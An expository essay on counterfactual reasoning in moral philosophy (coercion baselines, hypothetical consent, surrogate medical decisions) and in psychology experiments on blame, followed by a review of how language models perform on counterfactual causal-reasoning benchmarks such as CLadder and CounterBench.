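
### Threats, offers and baselines

A gunman who says "your money or your life" gets agreement but not valid consent, while a baker who says "pay me or you get no bread" gets both. Robert Nozick explained the difference in 1969 by comparing each proposal with a *baseline*, meaning how things would have gone without it in the normal and expected course of events. A threat makes the consequences of refusing worse than the baseline, while an offer makes the consequences of accepting better.

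What a person expects can differ from what morality requires. In Nozick's example, an owner beats his slave every day, then one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave does a certain job. The proposal is an offer compared with what the slave expects, but a threat compared with what morality requires, which is no beating and no slavery. Nozick uses whichever of these two courses of events the recipient prefers. The slave prefers the second, so the owner is making a threat. Critics object that the recipient's preference shouldn't determine whether a proposal is a threat or an offer.

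In his 1987 book on coercion, Alan Wertheimer relied mainly on a moral baseline, which compares a proposal with what the person is owed. Suppose nurses on a corrupt ward routinely demand bribes, and one tells a patient that the dose will cost $500. This is a threat even though the patient expected nothing better, because the nurse owes the patient the dose. The same proposal from a stranger with a spare vial would probably be an offer, though a hard-hearted one. *Notes to Coercion*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adds that Wertheimer thought several baselines could be useful, depending on the question at issue.

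The moral baseline makes it harder to argue that something is wrong because it is coercive. Nozick denied that an employer coerces a worker whose only choices are a low-paying job and starvation, because the employer acts within their rights. Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive wage offers*, objects that this makes coercion an essentially moral concept. If we must know people's rights before we can identify coercion, we can't use the claim that a worker was coerced to help settle what those rights are.

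Harry Frankfurt tried another way to avoid the trouble with expectations. *Coercion* (2026), a course handout, illustrates his objection with a merchant who raises prices. Customers are worse off than they expected, but the merchant is making a worse offer rather than a threat. Frankfurt proposed a "subtraction baseline", which leaves out whatever the person making the proposal would contribute. This baseline gives the right answer for the merchant and the slave owner, since without the owner there would be no beating. It seems to give the wrong answer for the nurse, because without the nurse there would be no dose either.

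*Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* calls accounts like Nozick's "coercee-focused" because they explain coercion by how the target's situation changes. It contrasts them with accounts that focus on the coercer. An account that focuses on the gunman's use of his power might need no baseline. But any theory that uses a baseline has the same problem as measures of harm that use a default action, because knowing what would have happened doesn't settle which baseline is right.

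### Agreement that nobody gave

Sometimes there is no actual consent to examine. John Rawls defended his principles of justice partly by arguing that rational people would agree to them in a suitably fair situation. Ronald Dworkin replied that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". If someone would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, before learning that it was valuable, nobody thereby has the right to buy it for $100 on Wednesday.

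Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, accepts part of this objection, because giving consent is using a power, and an unused power normally has no effect. He also considers the worry that hypothetical consent is redundant. If an unconscious patient would agree to a lifesaving blood transfusion because she wants to live, her wish to live seems to justify the transfusion by itself.

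Enoch answers the second worry by pointing out that patients could have many different reasons for agreeing. One might fear death, another might want to finish a philosophy paper, and a third might trust doctors. The doctor doesn't need to know which reason applies. The transfusion may be permissible because of the one thing these patients share, that they would have agreed to it. Similarly, a material's solubility in water can explain a biological fact even though several physical structures could make it soluble.

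This shows only that hypothetical consent *could* matter. To show that it does, Enoch compares two more unconscious patients who need a transfusion. In his example, one is a Christian Scientist whose religion forbids it, the other is terrified of needles, and both would refuse if they were conscious. Enoch thinks the doctor may treat the patient who fears needles, but that treating the Christian Scientist is at least more problematic.

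The simple counterfactual can't explain this difference, because it is the same for both patients. Asking what they would choose if they were rational doesn't help either, since we can suppose that both refusals are irrational. Enoch argues that the Christian Scientist identifies with her belief, so overriding her refusal goes against a belief that is part of who she is, while the anxious patient sees his fear as something to overcome. A better test is therefore what each would choose without the desires they don't endorse.

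Enoch then separates two reasons for respecting autonomy: *nonalienation*, which is living in line with one's own deep commitments, and *sovereignty*, which is having the final say. If his daughter, worried about his health, won't pass the salt he insists on having, she threatens none of his deep commitments but overrides a decision that is his to make. Hypothetical consent can serve nonalienation, but it can't replace sovereignty. This is why nobody can justify sex with a person who said no by claiming that the person would have said yes in other circumstances. Dworkin's objection holds whenever consent is meant to let someone decide.

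A patient's deep commitments may be all that matters, rather than what he would have chosen. Enoch tests this with an unconscious Christian Scientist who is sincere but weak-willed, and who would have given in and asked for the transfusion. His commitments count against treating him, but his hypothetical consent counts in favor. Enoch isn't sure what the doctor should do, but thinks the case differs from that of either a steadfast believer or a nonbeliever, so both factors seem to matter. This is weak evidence, since it rests on an uncertain intuition about one unusual patient. But even if only commitments matter, counterfactuals may be hard to avoid, because being committed to something seems to consist partly in how one would act.

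### Medicine

In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a surgeon hadn't warned a nineteen-year-old that an operation on his back carried about a 1% risk of paralysis. The patient was partly paralyzed afterward and sued. The federal appeals court in Washington held that doctors must disclose the risks that a reasonable patient would consider significant. But to win damages, a patient must also meet a but-for test by showing that a proper warning would have led to a decision against the treatment.

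The court asked what a prudent person in the patient's position would have decided, so that the answer wouldn't depend on the patient's own testimony. Almost anyone who has suffered a complication will sincerely say that they would have refused. This test protects doctors from hindsight, but a patient with an unusual reason for refusing may lose even if they would have refused. A patient who would have gone ahead even if warned also receives no compensation, though in Enoch's terms the doctor still failed to respect their sovereignty.

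Taylor argues in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance* that neither ignorance nor false beliefs make a patient's decisions less autonomous. If he is right, the duty to warn needs a basis other than autonomy, such as protecting patients' welfare.

When a patient can't decide, doctors often ask a relative or another *surrogate* to use *substituted judgment*, which means deciding as the patient would have. This roughly follows Pearl's three steps. The surrogate infers the patient's values from how they have lived, imagines the patient able to understand their present condition, and works out what they would say. Evidence for the first step isn't always available. In 1977 Massachusetts's highest court applied the standard to Joseph Saikewicz, a 67-year-old with leukemia. Because of a profound intellectual disability, he had never been able to make such decisions, so there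 was probably no fact about what he would have chosen.

Surrogates often wrongly predict what a patient would choose, even when the patient has a long record of choices. In 2006 David Shalowitz and colleagues combined 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in imagined illnesses and surrogates tried to predict their answers. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them or had discussed treatment preferences with them beforehand. These studies can't show whether the patients' own answers were right, because people may choose differently once they are ill.

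Such results led Annette Rid and David Wendler to propose in 2014 a statistical predictor based on the stated preferences of people with similar characteristics. In 2024 Brian Earp and colleagues, including Rid and Wendler, proposed a personalized version. They would fine-tune a language model on material such as a patient's own writings and medical records, then use it to predict what that patient would want and so inform the surrogate's decision. Either predictor could be right without working through Pearl's steps, and a surrogate could rely on it as the ward manager relied on the pathologist.

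Enoch's two patients show why accurate predictions might not be enough. A model trained on the anxious patient's messages might correctly predict that he would refuse the transfusion. The same prediction about the Christian Scientist would be equally accurate, but only her refusal would reflect a commitment she endorses. The anxious patient's sister might know that he is ashamed of his fear and wants to overcome it. A model with the right messages might infer this too, but a test that only compares predicted choices with stated ones wouldn't show whether it had.

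## What experiments show about how people judge

According to the process requirement, a person who blames someone has to work out what would have happened otherwise. Psychologists can test this, but a blame rating doesn't show how someone arrived at it. Guglielmo (2015), in *Moral judgment as information processing*, distinguishes the information that guides moral judgments from the psychological processes that generate them. If people blame a nurse less for a missed dose after reading that the patient was beyond help, they may have imagined the patient getting the dose and dying anyway, or they may have applied a rule that nobody is to blame in such cases. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to detect when people imagine alternatives, or change what people imagine and see whether their verdicts change.

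### Watching people simulate

To decide whether a soccer defender who deflects the ball into their own team's goal has scored an own goal, we have to judge whether the ball was already heading in. In *Eye-tracking causality* (2017), Gerstenberg, Peterson and colleagues looked for this kind of reasoning in people's eye movements. They showed participants 18 clips in which ball A strikes ball B, which then goes through a gate or misses it. One group rated whether B would have gone through if A hadn't been there. Another rated whether A caused B to go through or prevented it, in response to a question that didn't mention what would have happened without A. A control group rated only how clearly B had gone through or missed. The analysis covered 30 people, ten in each group.

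Before the balls collided, 23% of the eye movements of people judging causes landed near the path B would have taken without A. The figure was 22% for people asked the counterfactual question and 6% for people judging the outcome. Causal ratings also closely matched predictions based on the answers to the counterfactual question (r = .92, where 1 would be a perfect match). People were less willing to say that A caused B to go through if B would have gone through anyway, even though A had plainly hit it, a result that a pure production theory of causation would not predict.

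The groups were small, and the clips had no moral content. Gerstenberg and colleagues also point out that people who look ahead before a collision are, strictly speaking, predicting what will happen without A. Their second analysis followed each person's gaze until B reached the gate or missed. People judging causes still looked along B's alternative path far more than the control group did, but A's actual path often overlapped with it, so some of those looks may have been at A. The study is good evidence that people simulate alternatives without instructions when they judge physical causes, but it doesn't show that they have to.

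### Changing what people imagine

*Counterfactuals, Control, and Causation* (Gilbert, Spellman and colleagues, 2015) reports three experiments, closer to everyday blame, on what people knew beforehand. In the first, as Gilbert describes it, participants read about Julia, whose lawnmower malfunctions and destroys her prize-winning tulips. Half also read that her mechanic had told her the mower was prone to malfunctions. They rated Julia as more of a cause than the other participants did, although in both versions she did the same thing and didn't want to lose her tulips.

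In the next experiment, Josh lends Sarah his car and she has a serious accident. Participants saw Josh as more of a cause if he knew that the brakes were having problems. But if he had also warned Sarah, their ratings fell nearly to the level they gave when he didn't know about the brakes. Gilbert's explanation is that the warning rules out an obvious thought, "if only he had warned her". The warning also makes Josh less careless, so this result doesn't establish that anyone imagined an alternative.

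In the last experiment, participants listed four ways the tulips could have survived, then rated Julia. Whether or not she knew about the mower, people listed changes they thought would have worked. When she did know, they listed changes they thought she had more control over, and this predicted higher causal ratings. This result comes from a *mediation* analysis, a statistical check on whether one thing's effect on another could run through a third, which can't prove that it does. The instructions also made everyone imagine alternatives, which some people might not have done otherwise.

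*The causal role of counterfactuals in responsibility ascriptions to ignorant agents* (Kovacevic, Kominsky and colleagues, 2025) studied what people imagine and also tried to change it. In one story, Rose parks in a space reserved for people with disabilities, and a man who can't park anywhere misses his weekly therapy. Depending on the version, Rose knows the space is reserved, could learn this by reading a sign, could learn it only by waiting for an attendant, or can't know because someone moved the sign. Each of 284 people read one version of one story, completed the sentence "If only…" four times, and rated the main character's responsibility from 1 to 5.

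When the character could easily have found out, 86% of participants first imagined them doing so. When the character had no way to know, participants most often (46%) first imagined that the information might have been more available. Participants gave similar responsibility ratings to a character who knew and one who ignored an easy chance to find out. In the mediation analysis, the kind of alternative participants first imagined accounted for about a quarter (0.160 out of 0.680) of the effect that the character's knowledge had on responsibility ratings.

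A second experiment with 346 people used only the stories in which finding out took effort. Some completed a sentence about what the wrongdoer could have done to find out, and the rest completed one about what the victim could have done. Those who thought about the victim held the wrongdoer less responsible (b = −0.81 in an ordinal regression, which isn't a difference in scale points). There was no neutral group, so either prompt could have moved the ratings. But both groups read the same facts, so what they imagined must have affected their verdicts.

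Imagining alternatives can also make people condemn an act less. Tepe and Byrne (2022), in *Cognitive processes in imaginative moral shifts*, asked people about acts such as an airplane passenger demanding that a stewardess move a Muslim passenger he doesn't want to sit next to. Participants rated how acceptable each act was, completed a sentence about when it would have been morally acceptable, and rated it again. Byrne (2026), in *Imaginative Thought*, reports that ratings generally rose from around 5–10 out of 100 to about 45–50.

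In the first of these experiments, 186 participants judged either immoral acts or merely unreasonable ones. Ratings rose by 1.69 standard deviations among people who had 20 seconds to read the story and imagine something, and by 1.30 among people who had as long as they liked. (The standard deviation here measures how much the changes in people's ratings varied.) In a control group that wrote a title for each act instead, the change was only 0.29, too small to count as reliable given how many comparisons the researchers made.

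These effects are large, but they don't show that people needed a counterfactual to condemn the passenger. Participants had already firmly condemned him before anyone asked them to imagine anything. Many then imagined that the Muslim passenger had been rude or threatening, which replaces the reason for the demand with a better one. This didn't require them to work out how events would have unfolded, as judging a missed dose would.

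### The path model of blame

Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, offer an account that could explain why Rose's case invites thoughts about alternatives and the airplane passenger's doesn't. In their *path model*, a person who assigns blame goes through these steps:

1. Notice that an event violated a norm.
2. Decide whether a person or group caused it. If nobody did, there may be anger or sadness, but no blame.
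3. Decide whether the agent brought it about intentionally.
4. If so, consider the agent's reasons. Blame is low if the reasons justify the act and high if they don't.
5. If not, consider whether the agent *should* have prevented the event and whether the agent *could* have.

A manager who learns that a nurse withheld a dose out of spite would go from step 3 to the nurse's reasons. If the nurse forgot the dose, the manager would instead ask whether giving it was the nurse's job and whether the nurse could have given it. Whether the nurse could have prevented the death is a counterfactual question, because the answer depends on what would have happened if the nurse had looked at the chart. In the path model, people ask that question only about unintended outcomes.

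People may still use counterfactuals at step 2. To decide that the spiteful nurse caused the patient's death, and didn't just do something vicious, the manager has to know whether the dose would have worked. If the nurse had stabbed the patient, the manager would hardly need a counterfactual to decide that the nurse caused the death.

Malle and colleagues' model also allows shortcuts. Each step can be automatic or deliberate, conscious or unconscious. In an earlier version, which they called a "step model", people could skip steps or fill in default answers (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2012). A manager who assumes without checking that a nurse could have given a dose is using such a default.

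### When the verdict shapes the counterfactual

The path model puts causation before blame, but moral judgments also affect what people call a cause. In *Unifying morality's influence on non-moral judgments*, Phillips, Luguri and Knobe (2015) used a story in which a professor and an administrative assistant each take a pen from a receptionist's desk, leaving the receptionist without one when she needs to write down an important message. Professors are allowed to take pens in one version but not in the other. The shortage depended equally on the professor taking a pen in both versions, yet people rated him as much more of a cause when he broke the rule. In that version, they also thought it more relevant to consider that he might not have taken a pen.

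Phillips and colleagues then tested whether alternatives matter when nobody has done anything wrong. They took the version in which professors may take pens and had some people write about what else the professor could have decided, while others summarized the story. They ran the same pair of studies on three other stories. In one, a captain keeps his ship from sinking by throwing overboard either his wife or her expensive cargo. In another, a doctor disconnects a dying homeless man from a respirator, out of either contempt or concern for his dignity. The third is about a company chairman who doesn't care whether a profitable program helps or harms the environment, and it concerns whether people think he acted intentionally. For the pen, captain and doctor stories, each study had about 400 participants when it compared wrong acts with acceptable ones, and between 106 and 239 when it compared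 the writing tasks. The table gives the average ratings for those three stories on a scale from 1 to 7, with the difference in standard deviations (d) in brackets:

| Rating | Wrong act vs. acceptable act | Acceptable act: wrote about alternatives vs. summarized |
|---|---|---|
| The professor caused the problem | 4.82 vs. 2.39 (d = 1.56) | 3.04 vs. 2.34 (d = 0.42) |
| The captain was forced to do it | 2.54 vs. 5.56 (d = 2.00) | 5.46 vs. 6.17 (d = 0.46) |
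| The doctor ended the man's life, rather than allowing it to end | 4.54 vs. 3.01 (d = 0.71) | 3.46 vs. 2.90 (d = 0.27) |

Writing about alternatives moved every rating in the same direction as wrongdoing did, though much less. Jonathan Kominsky and Jonathan Phillips found something similar in *Immoral professors and malfunctioning tools* (2019). As Kovacevic and colleagues summarize it, people saw an agent as more of a cause if they had considered how the agent could have acted differently than if they had considered how a machine could have worked better.

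If Phillips and colleagues are right, people think about the professor leaving the pen because they have already judged that he shouldn't have taken it, so that judgment can't depend on the counterfactual. But the pen study's data also fit the opposite order, in which people first decide that the professor caused the problem and then find the alternative relevant.

The psychologist Mark Alicke has long argued that people often blame first and then adjust their view of the facts to support the blame. *Mental states* (Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues, 2026) describes his experiment on a driver who has an accident while speeding. Participants attributed worse states of mind, such as recklessness or selfishness, to a driver hurrying to hide cocaine than to one hurrying to hide an anniversary gift, although the act and the outcome were the same. *Causal Conceptions in Social Explanation and Moral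 Evaluation* (Alicke, Mandel and colleagues, 2015) describes how seeing someone as the cause of harm increases blame, and how blaming someone also makes them seem more of a cause.

Blame-first theories have trouble explaining the case of the professor who was allowed to take a pen. He did nothing wrong, yet people who wrote about what else he could have done saw him as more of a cause. Julia's case is less clear, because someone might fault her for using a mower she knew was unreliable. Spellman suggests in *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals* that people may go back and forth between blame and causal reasoning, using counterfactuals throughout. This theory fits the evidence better than a fixed order does, but its flexibility makes it hard to refute.

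People can also pick counterfactuals to suit a verdict they already want. Effron, Epstude and Roese (2024), in *Motivated Counterfactual Thinking and Moral Inconsistency*, argue that this is easier than distorting facts, because nobody can rerun history to check. People can choose which alternative to imagine. When asked how the COVID-19 situation would be if Donald Trump had won in 2020, Republicans tended to say a lot better and Democrats a lot worse. They can also choose whether to treat an alternative as a contrast with reality or as something that nearly happened. In one experiment, participants thought less of a boy who declined to cheat on a test if they believed he knew about a hidden camera, apparently because they imagined that he would have cheated without it.

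The COVID-19 answers could reflect honest disagreement about how well each president would have done. Effron and colleagues have stronger evidence that people also adjust how much weight they give a counterfactual. Among people who agreed that a catastrophic cyberattack had nearly happened under Joe Biden, Trump supporters blamed Biden for it more than Biden supporters did. So someone can work out a counterfactual and still fail the sensitivity requirement, because their own party loyalty isn't a morally relevant fact about the case.

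### Agents who could not have done otherwise

Philosophers who argue about Frankfurt's cases usually treat whether an agent had an alternative as a question to settle before deciding on blame. The captain story makes this look doubtful as a description of ordinary judgment. In one version the captain throws his cargo overboard, and in the other he throws his wife. Both versions state that this was the only way to keep the ship from capsizing. People mostly agreed that he was forced to throw the cargo, but mostly denied that he was forced to throw his wife. They needn't be mistaken, since he could have let the ship sink, and that option is worth taking seriously when saving the ship means killing someone. But the difference means that "he had no choice" is partly a moral judgment, much as a proposal may count as a threat only relative to a moral baseline.

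People usually blame someone less for what that person couldn't control. One explanation is that they infer a lack of intent, as when someone hits another person during a seizure. Martin and Cushman (2016) doubt that this explains sympathy for Charles Whitman, who carried out a mass shooting in Texas in 1966 and was found to have a brain tumor. Whitman seems to have meant to kill. If people excuse him because they think he couldn't have stopped himself, that would count against the path model, in which the capacity to prevent an outcome matters only when the outcome was unintended.

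Kupfer and colleagues report that people blame an agent much less for a harm that seems uncontrollable, but don't similarly reduce their praise when a good outcome was beyond the agent's control. They suggest that people demand less evidence for praise because it doesn't harm the person praised and rarely provokes retaliation.

### What children judge before they master counterfactuals

If every moral judgment required counterfactual reasoning, children couldn't make any until they could reason that way. According to Kupfer and colleagues, three-year-olds already blame people for harm, often as much for accidents as for deliberate acts. At four or five, children become less likely to call an accident "naughty", but they still base their views on punishment on the outcome until about seven.

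Some counterfactual questions remain hard for longer. In a story used in a study that Byrne describes, a child named Betty wants to write a letter to a friend, but her father tells her to do her homework, and she starts writing. The experimenters asked what her reason for writing would have been if her father hadn't told her to do her homework. About a third of six-year-olds got this wrong, along with a question about what someone who hadn't heard the father would believe. By eight, most children answered both correctly.

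So children condemn harm and begin to excuse accidents well before they can reliably answer questions like the one about Betty. In the interview *Eye-Tracking Uncovers Cognitive Mechanisms Underlying High Level Human Judgments*, a researcher on the eye-tracking study called the late development of counterfactual thinking "puzzling" if causal judgments require counterfactual simulation. The researcher suggested that children may simulate alternatives implicitly long before they can answer questions about them. This is plausible, since Betty's case requires a child to keep track of two reasons at once and ignore the real one. Children may also manage simpler questions, such as where a ball would be if nobody had moved it, by about the age they begin to excuse accidents.

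The three-year-olds are therefore the best evidence against the claim that moral judgment always requires a process of counterfactual reasoning. But their judgments are crude by adult standards, because they often fail to excuse accidents. Kupfer and colleagues suspect that young children understand intentions but care more about whether people are careful. Either way, children seem able to condemn a harm before they can work out whether anyone could have avoided it.

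### Which verdicts seem to need the process

Judgments of wrongness seem to need counterfactual reasoning least. Cushman (2008) challenged the common assumption that a single process combines causes and intentions into one moral judgment. In his experiments, how wrong people thought an act was depended mainly on whether the agent wanted to cause harm and believed it would happen. Blame and punishment also depended heavily on the harm the agent caused. A person can therefore judge that a failed poisoning was wrong without considering what would have happened otherwise. People can also assign blame for a deliberate act without counterfactual reasoning, provided it is obvious who caused the harm.

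Verdicts about consent often don't follow the counterfactual at all, as Sommers found when most participants judged that the deceived Ellen had consented.

Judgments of blame for unintended harm are the most likely to involve working out an alternative to what happened. Kupfer and colleagues report that people who have to do a distracting task judge accidents more harshly, but not failed attempts to harm. This would be expected if excusing an accident takes an extra step, although that step might be overriding a reaction to the harm rather than imagining how the agent could have avoided it. Causal judgments are also likely to involve working out an alternative when the answer isn't obvious. Participants in the eye-tracking study looked along B's alternative path most often when it was unclear whether B would have gone through the gate.

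Even in these cases, the experiments show that people often use counterfactuals and that changing the counterfactuals changes the verdicts, but they don't show that people need counterfactuals to reach those verdicts. A ward manager with a written rule and a pathologist's report can apply the rule without imagining what would have happened otherwise. If no rule applies, as when two alarms go off at once, the manager has to work out what would have happened otherwise or find someone else who can.

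## How well language models answer counterfactual questions

To answer counterfactual questions reliably, a language model must be accurate, give consistent answers however a question is worded, and handle kinds of cases its developers never trained it on. For example, a hospital might ask whether a missed dose would have saved a patient. If the model correctly answers "probably", it should give the same answer when someone rewords the question or asks on behalf of the nurse's lawyer. A model can have a good average score without being consistent or handling new kinds of cases, especially if its training text included similar test questions.

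### Recall or reasoning

A model trained on thousands of statements that smoking causes cancer can answer questions about smoking without reasoning about causes. In 2023, Matej Zečević and colleagues popularized the name "causal parrots" for systems that work this way.

Chi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, argue that language models manage only "level-1" causal reasoning, which retrieves causal knowledge stored during training, and not "level-2", which works out something new. One of their arguments is that predicting the next word teaches a model the order of words, which is a poor guide to the order of cause and effect, since a sentence can mention a school's closure before the rain that caused it. This shows only that word order alone can't teach a model about causes. Chi and colleagues themselves allow that a model may learn the right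 relation by seeing it phrased in many ways.

One experiment tested four models on questions written from news articles published after the models had finished training. All four scored much lower than on older tests, and Claude 3 Opus, the best known of them, got less than 70% on the harder version of the new test. This is what one would expect if the models were repeating what they had seen in training, but the new questions may also have been harder, since some included deliberately misleading options. All four models are now several generations old.

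### Formal questions

One way to rule out recall is to put all the causal facts a model needs into the question. Zhijing Jin and colleagues did this in 2023 with the CLadder benchmark. *CRAwDAD* (Vamosi and Forkert, 2026) reports that CLadder has 10,112 yes/no questions across Pearl's three levels, 3,792 of them at the counterfactual level. A program based on Pearl's methods computes the correct answers. Some questions use nonsense words or contradict common sense, so that stored knowledge won't help.

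*CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reprints a counterfactual question from CLadder. With its grammar corrected, the question reads: blowing out the candle, together with the candle having wax, makes the room dark. The candle has wax. Would the room be dark if nobody had blown out the candle? Let $B$ be 1 if someone blows out the candle, $W$ be 1 if it has wax, and $R$ be 1 if the room is dark, so that $R = B \wedge W$.

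1. Take what the question states about the case: $W=1$.
2. Set $B$ to 0 and leave the equation for $R$ alone.
3. Recompute: $R = 0 \wedge 1 = 0$. The room would not be dark, so the answer is no.

A companion question replaces blowing out the candle with having a brother. The solution is the same, but common sense no longer helps in finding it.

Other CLadder questions test whether a model mistakes a correlation for a causal effect. In one, talent and hard work each help students get into elite colleges, and the two have a correlation of −0.66 among admitted students. The model must say whether talent affects how hard these students work. The correct answer is no. A student who got in without much talent probably worked hard, so admission alone is enough to produce the correlation. Such questions are called *collider* questions because two causes meet in one effect. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning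 model, made this mistake until another model pointed it out.

In 2023, GPT-4 had the best result on the CLadder benchmark, 70.4%, with a prompt that led it through the causal steps. It scored 62.05% on the counterfactual questions. Vamosi and Forkert tested two mid-sized open reasoning models, which scored 71.5% and 67.9% on the counterfactual questions. Both scores rose to about 80% when the models debated their answers.

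The newest models do much better. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) used CLadder's generator to make 9,866 new questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo got 55.5% of them right, which is close to chance, while GPT-5.5 got 94.7% right with reasoning switched on.

### Shortcuts in CLadder

Clarke and colleagues doubt that these high scores come from causal reasoning. CLadder has been public since 2023 and people have copied it widely, so many newer models have probably seen it in training. Even models that never saw the fresh questions could have learned shortcuts that work on anything the generator produces.

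To find out how far shortcuts can go, the researchers trained a random forest, a simple program that combines many small decision trees, using only surface features such as the length of the question, the first two probabilities in it, and whether it contained words like "or" and "instead of". It scored 87%. Many questions about whether a treatment raises the chance of an outcome can be answered by comparing only the first two probabilities. In collider questions, the answer is always no if the question asks whether one thing affects another, and always yes if it asks whether it does *not*. The question generator prints a correlation but never uses it to set the answer.

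The overall score hides large differences between types of question, however. These are some of Clarke and colleagues' results, in percent:

| | All questions | Deterministic counterfactuals (like the candle) | Collider questions (like talent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 86.8 | 48.6 | 100.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 55.5 | 52.1 | 55.6 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 71.0 | 67.1 | 62.5 |
| GPT-5.5, reasoning off | 81.4 | 70.1 | 56.9 |
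| GPT-5.5, reasoning on | 94.7 | 94.0 | 94.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning off | 84.4 | 72.2 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning on | 93.5 | 93.4 | 69.7 |

On questions like the one about the candle, the random forest did no better than guessing, while both newer models scored above 93% with reasoning on. So the shortcuts the forest found can't explain the models' success on the questions that matter most here. The models also gained more than 20 points on these questions from writing out intermediate steps, which suggests that the steps contribute to the answers. GPT-5.6 Sol got 30% of the collider questions wrong, though it should have found them easiest if it had simply learned the generator's patterns, since one word determines the answer.

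The models could still be using shortcuts elsewhere, or subtler ones that the forest missed. Clarke and colleagues also trained four open models on CLadder questions. These models scored 52% to 64% before this training. All passed 80% after 2,000 examples and 94% after 16,000, and the small ones improved about as fast as the large one. So a developer who included CLadder in a model's training data could easily have raised its score without meaning to.

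The researchers then deleted text that a formal solution needs: the background conditions, the causal graph or both. The accuracy of five frontier models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. This small drop is less damaging than it looks. If a question gives survival rates of 80% with a drug and 50% without, and asks whether the drug improves survival, almost anyone will say yes without a causal graph, by assuming that nothing else explains the difference. A model's answer may rest on the same careless assumption, but the model needn't have learned it from CLadder.

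In a harder version of the test, the researchers removed some or all of the probabilities so nobody could calculate the answer. Scores should have dropped to 50%, but the models stayed 11 to 21 points above that. Part of this gap has legitimate explanations too. In some questions, the graph alone shows that one variable can't affect another, so a good reasoner doesn't need the numbers. A model may also guess from everyday knowledge which way an effect goes. It is unclear how much of the gap these explanations cover, and shortcuts could easily account for the rest.

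Clarke and colleagues' most troubling result is that small changes in a question's wording can determine whether GPT-5.2 answers it correctly, even when the versions look equally hard. The model answered one question correctly in all 100 attempts, but got it wrong almost every time when the researchers deleted "hard" from "hard-working". On a nearly identical question with different variable names, it was right only 8% of the time. These results probably came from the model with reasoning off, since it gets 74.9% of questions of this type right in that mode and 99.1% with reasoning on.

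### The same model at 50% and at 84%

CounterBench, Chen and colleagues' benchmark, is a good second test. Its 1,200 questions resemble CLadder's but use made-up names throughout, and half the answers are yes. In one question, Nuv causes Splee and Druk. The *absence* of Druk causes Plog, and Plog causes Skrim. Skrim or Druk causes Zimb, which causes Yurd, which causes Wrox. Would Wrox occur without Nuv and Splee?

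One counterfactual question asks whether Wrox would occur without Nuv. The answer is yes, because without Nuv there is no Druk, and without Druk there is Plog, which leads in turn to Skrim, Zimb, Yurd and Wrox. Given a prompt that prescribes causal steps, a model drew the graph correctly but wrongly inferred that without Druk there is no Plog, and answered no. In a sample of wrong answers under this prompt, 86% contained a faulty inference of this sort, and far fewer came from misreading the causal relations.

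The answers assume a closed world, in which an event happens exactly when its stated causes make it happen. People can learn this convention. Two doctoral students who knew causal inference scored 97.75% on a sample of 200 questions after receiving practice examples and detailed guidelines.

Most of the models Chen and colleagues tested scored near chance when given the plain question. GPT-4o scored 52.8%, and GPT-4o mini gave the same answer to every question in four of the five categories. GPT-4o's score rose to 75.8% with a prompt that prescribed causal steps, and to 89.4% with CoIn, a more elaborate prompt with worked examples and a final check.

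Clarke and colleagues gave CounterBench to seven older and newer OpenAI models, and every one scored between 48.6% and 52.2%. They take this as a sign that success on CLadder doesn't carry over to new questions. They asked for one-word answers, which may well explain the results with reasoning off, since a model then has no room to work through a chain of six causes. But GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also took the test with reasoning on, which let them work through the steps before answering, and they scored 50.3% and 52.1%.

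Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) report much higher scores in *The Illusion of What If*. The same model, GPT-5.5, scored 83.6% on CounterBench, and five other frontier models scored between 76.7% and 85.7%. GPT-5.5 can evidently answer most of the questions under some conditions, so the models' low scores in the earlier test are more likely due to its set-up than to a lack of ability. Clarke and colleagues' prompt may have discouraged long reasoning, or their questions may have differed, since their table calls the data "CounterBench Alpha".

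The higher scores aren't conclusive either. Clarke and colleagues' random forest reached 79.1% on CounterBench, a result they describe as transfer from CLadder. This is odd, because the forest did no better than guessing on CLadder's own deterministic counterfactuals, but it suggests that CounterBench has shortcuts too. Most of the frontier models in Wang and colleagues' test did about as well as the forest. A model that scores 50% in one test and 84% in another on nominally the same benchmark isn't consistent, whatever the cause.

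Neither the question about the candle nor the one about Wrox tests Pearl's first step, inferring hidden conditions from a known outcome. The candle question states that the candle has wax, and the Wrox question doesn't give an outcome to learn from. To answer either, a model only has to change a variable and follow the consequences. Some CounterBench questions include an observation, and they seem somewhat harder. With CoIn, GPT-4o got 100% of the basic questions right but 89.6% of those with an observed condition.

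### Premises that contradict what a model knows

Answering a counterfactual question requires setting aside something true. One example is "If Toronto were in Japan, what currency would a taxi driver there expect?" To answer "yen", a model has to combine the false premise about Toronto with a fact about Japan. If it answers "Canadian dollars", it has ignored the premise.

Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, tested models on questions that combine facts in this way, and found that the models often relied on their stored knowledge alone. Simple additional training didn't reliably fix this and often damaged the models' existing knowledge. Balappanawar, Bonagiri and colleagues (2025), in *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond*, tested 11 models on six sets of logic questions. Accuracy fell by an average of 14% when the premises contradicted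 what the models knew. As a remedy, they propose having a model flag any such conflict before it reasons.

These results may already be out of date for formal questions. Clarke and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, with reasoning enabled, on the CLadder questions designed to contradict common sense. It scored 95.2%, slightly higher than on the ordinary questions. The model may have seen CLadder in training, but its score showed no sign of the earlier drop on these questions.

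A harder test would use questions that no model can have memorized. *RE-IMAGINE* (Xu, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025) generates them by turning an existing question into a short computer program, changing the program, and running it to get the correct answer. In one example, a woman has 16 eggs, eats 3, bakes muffins with 4, and sells the rest for $2 each, earning $18. One change adds the assumption that she had used 6 eggs for the muffins, which makes the answer $14. Other changes add an irrelevant fact or make one quantity depend on another. GPT, Llama and Phi models all did worse as the changes became more demanding.

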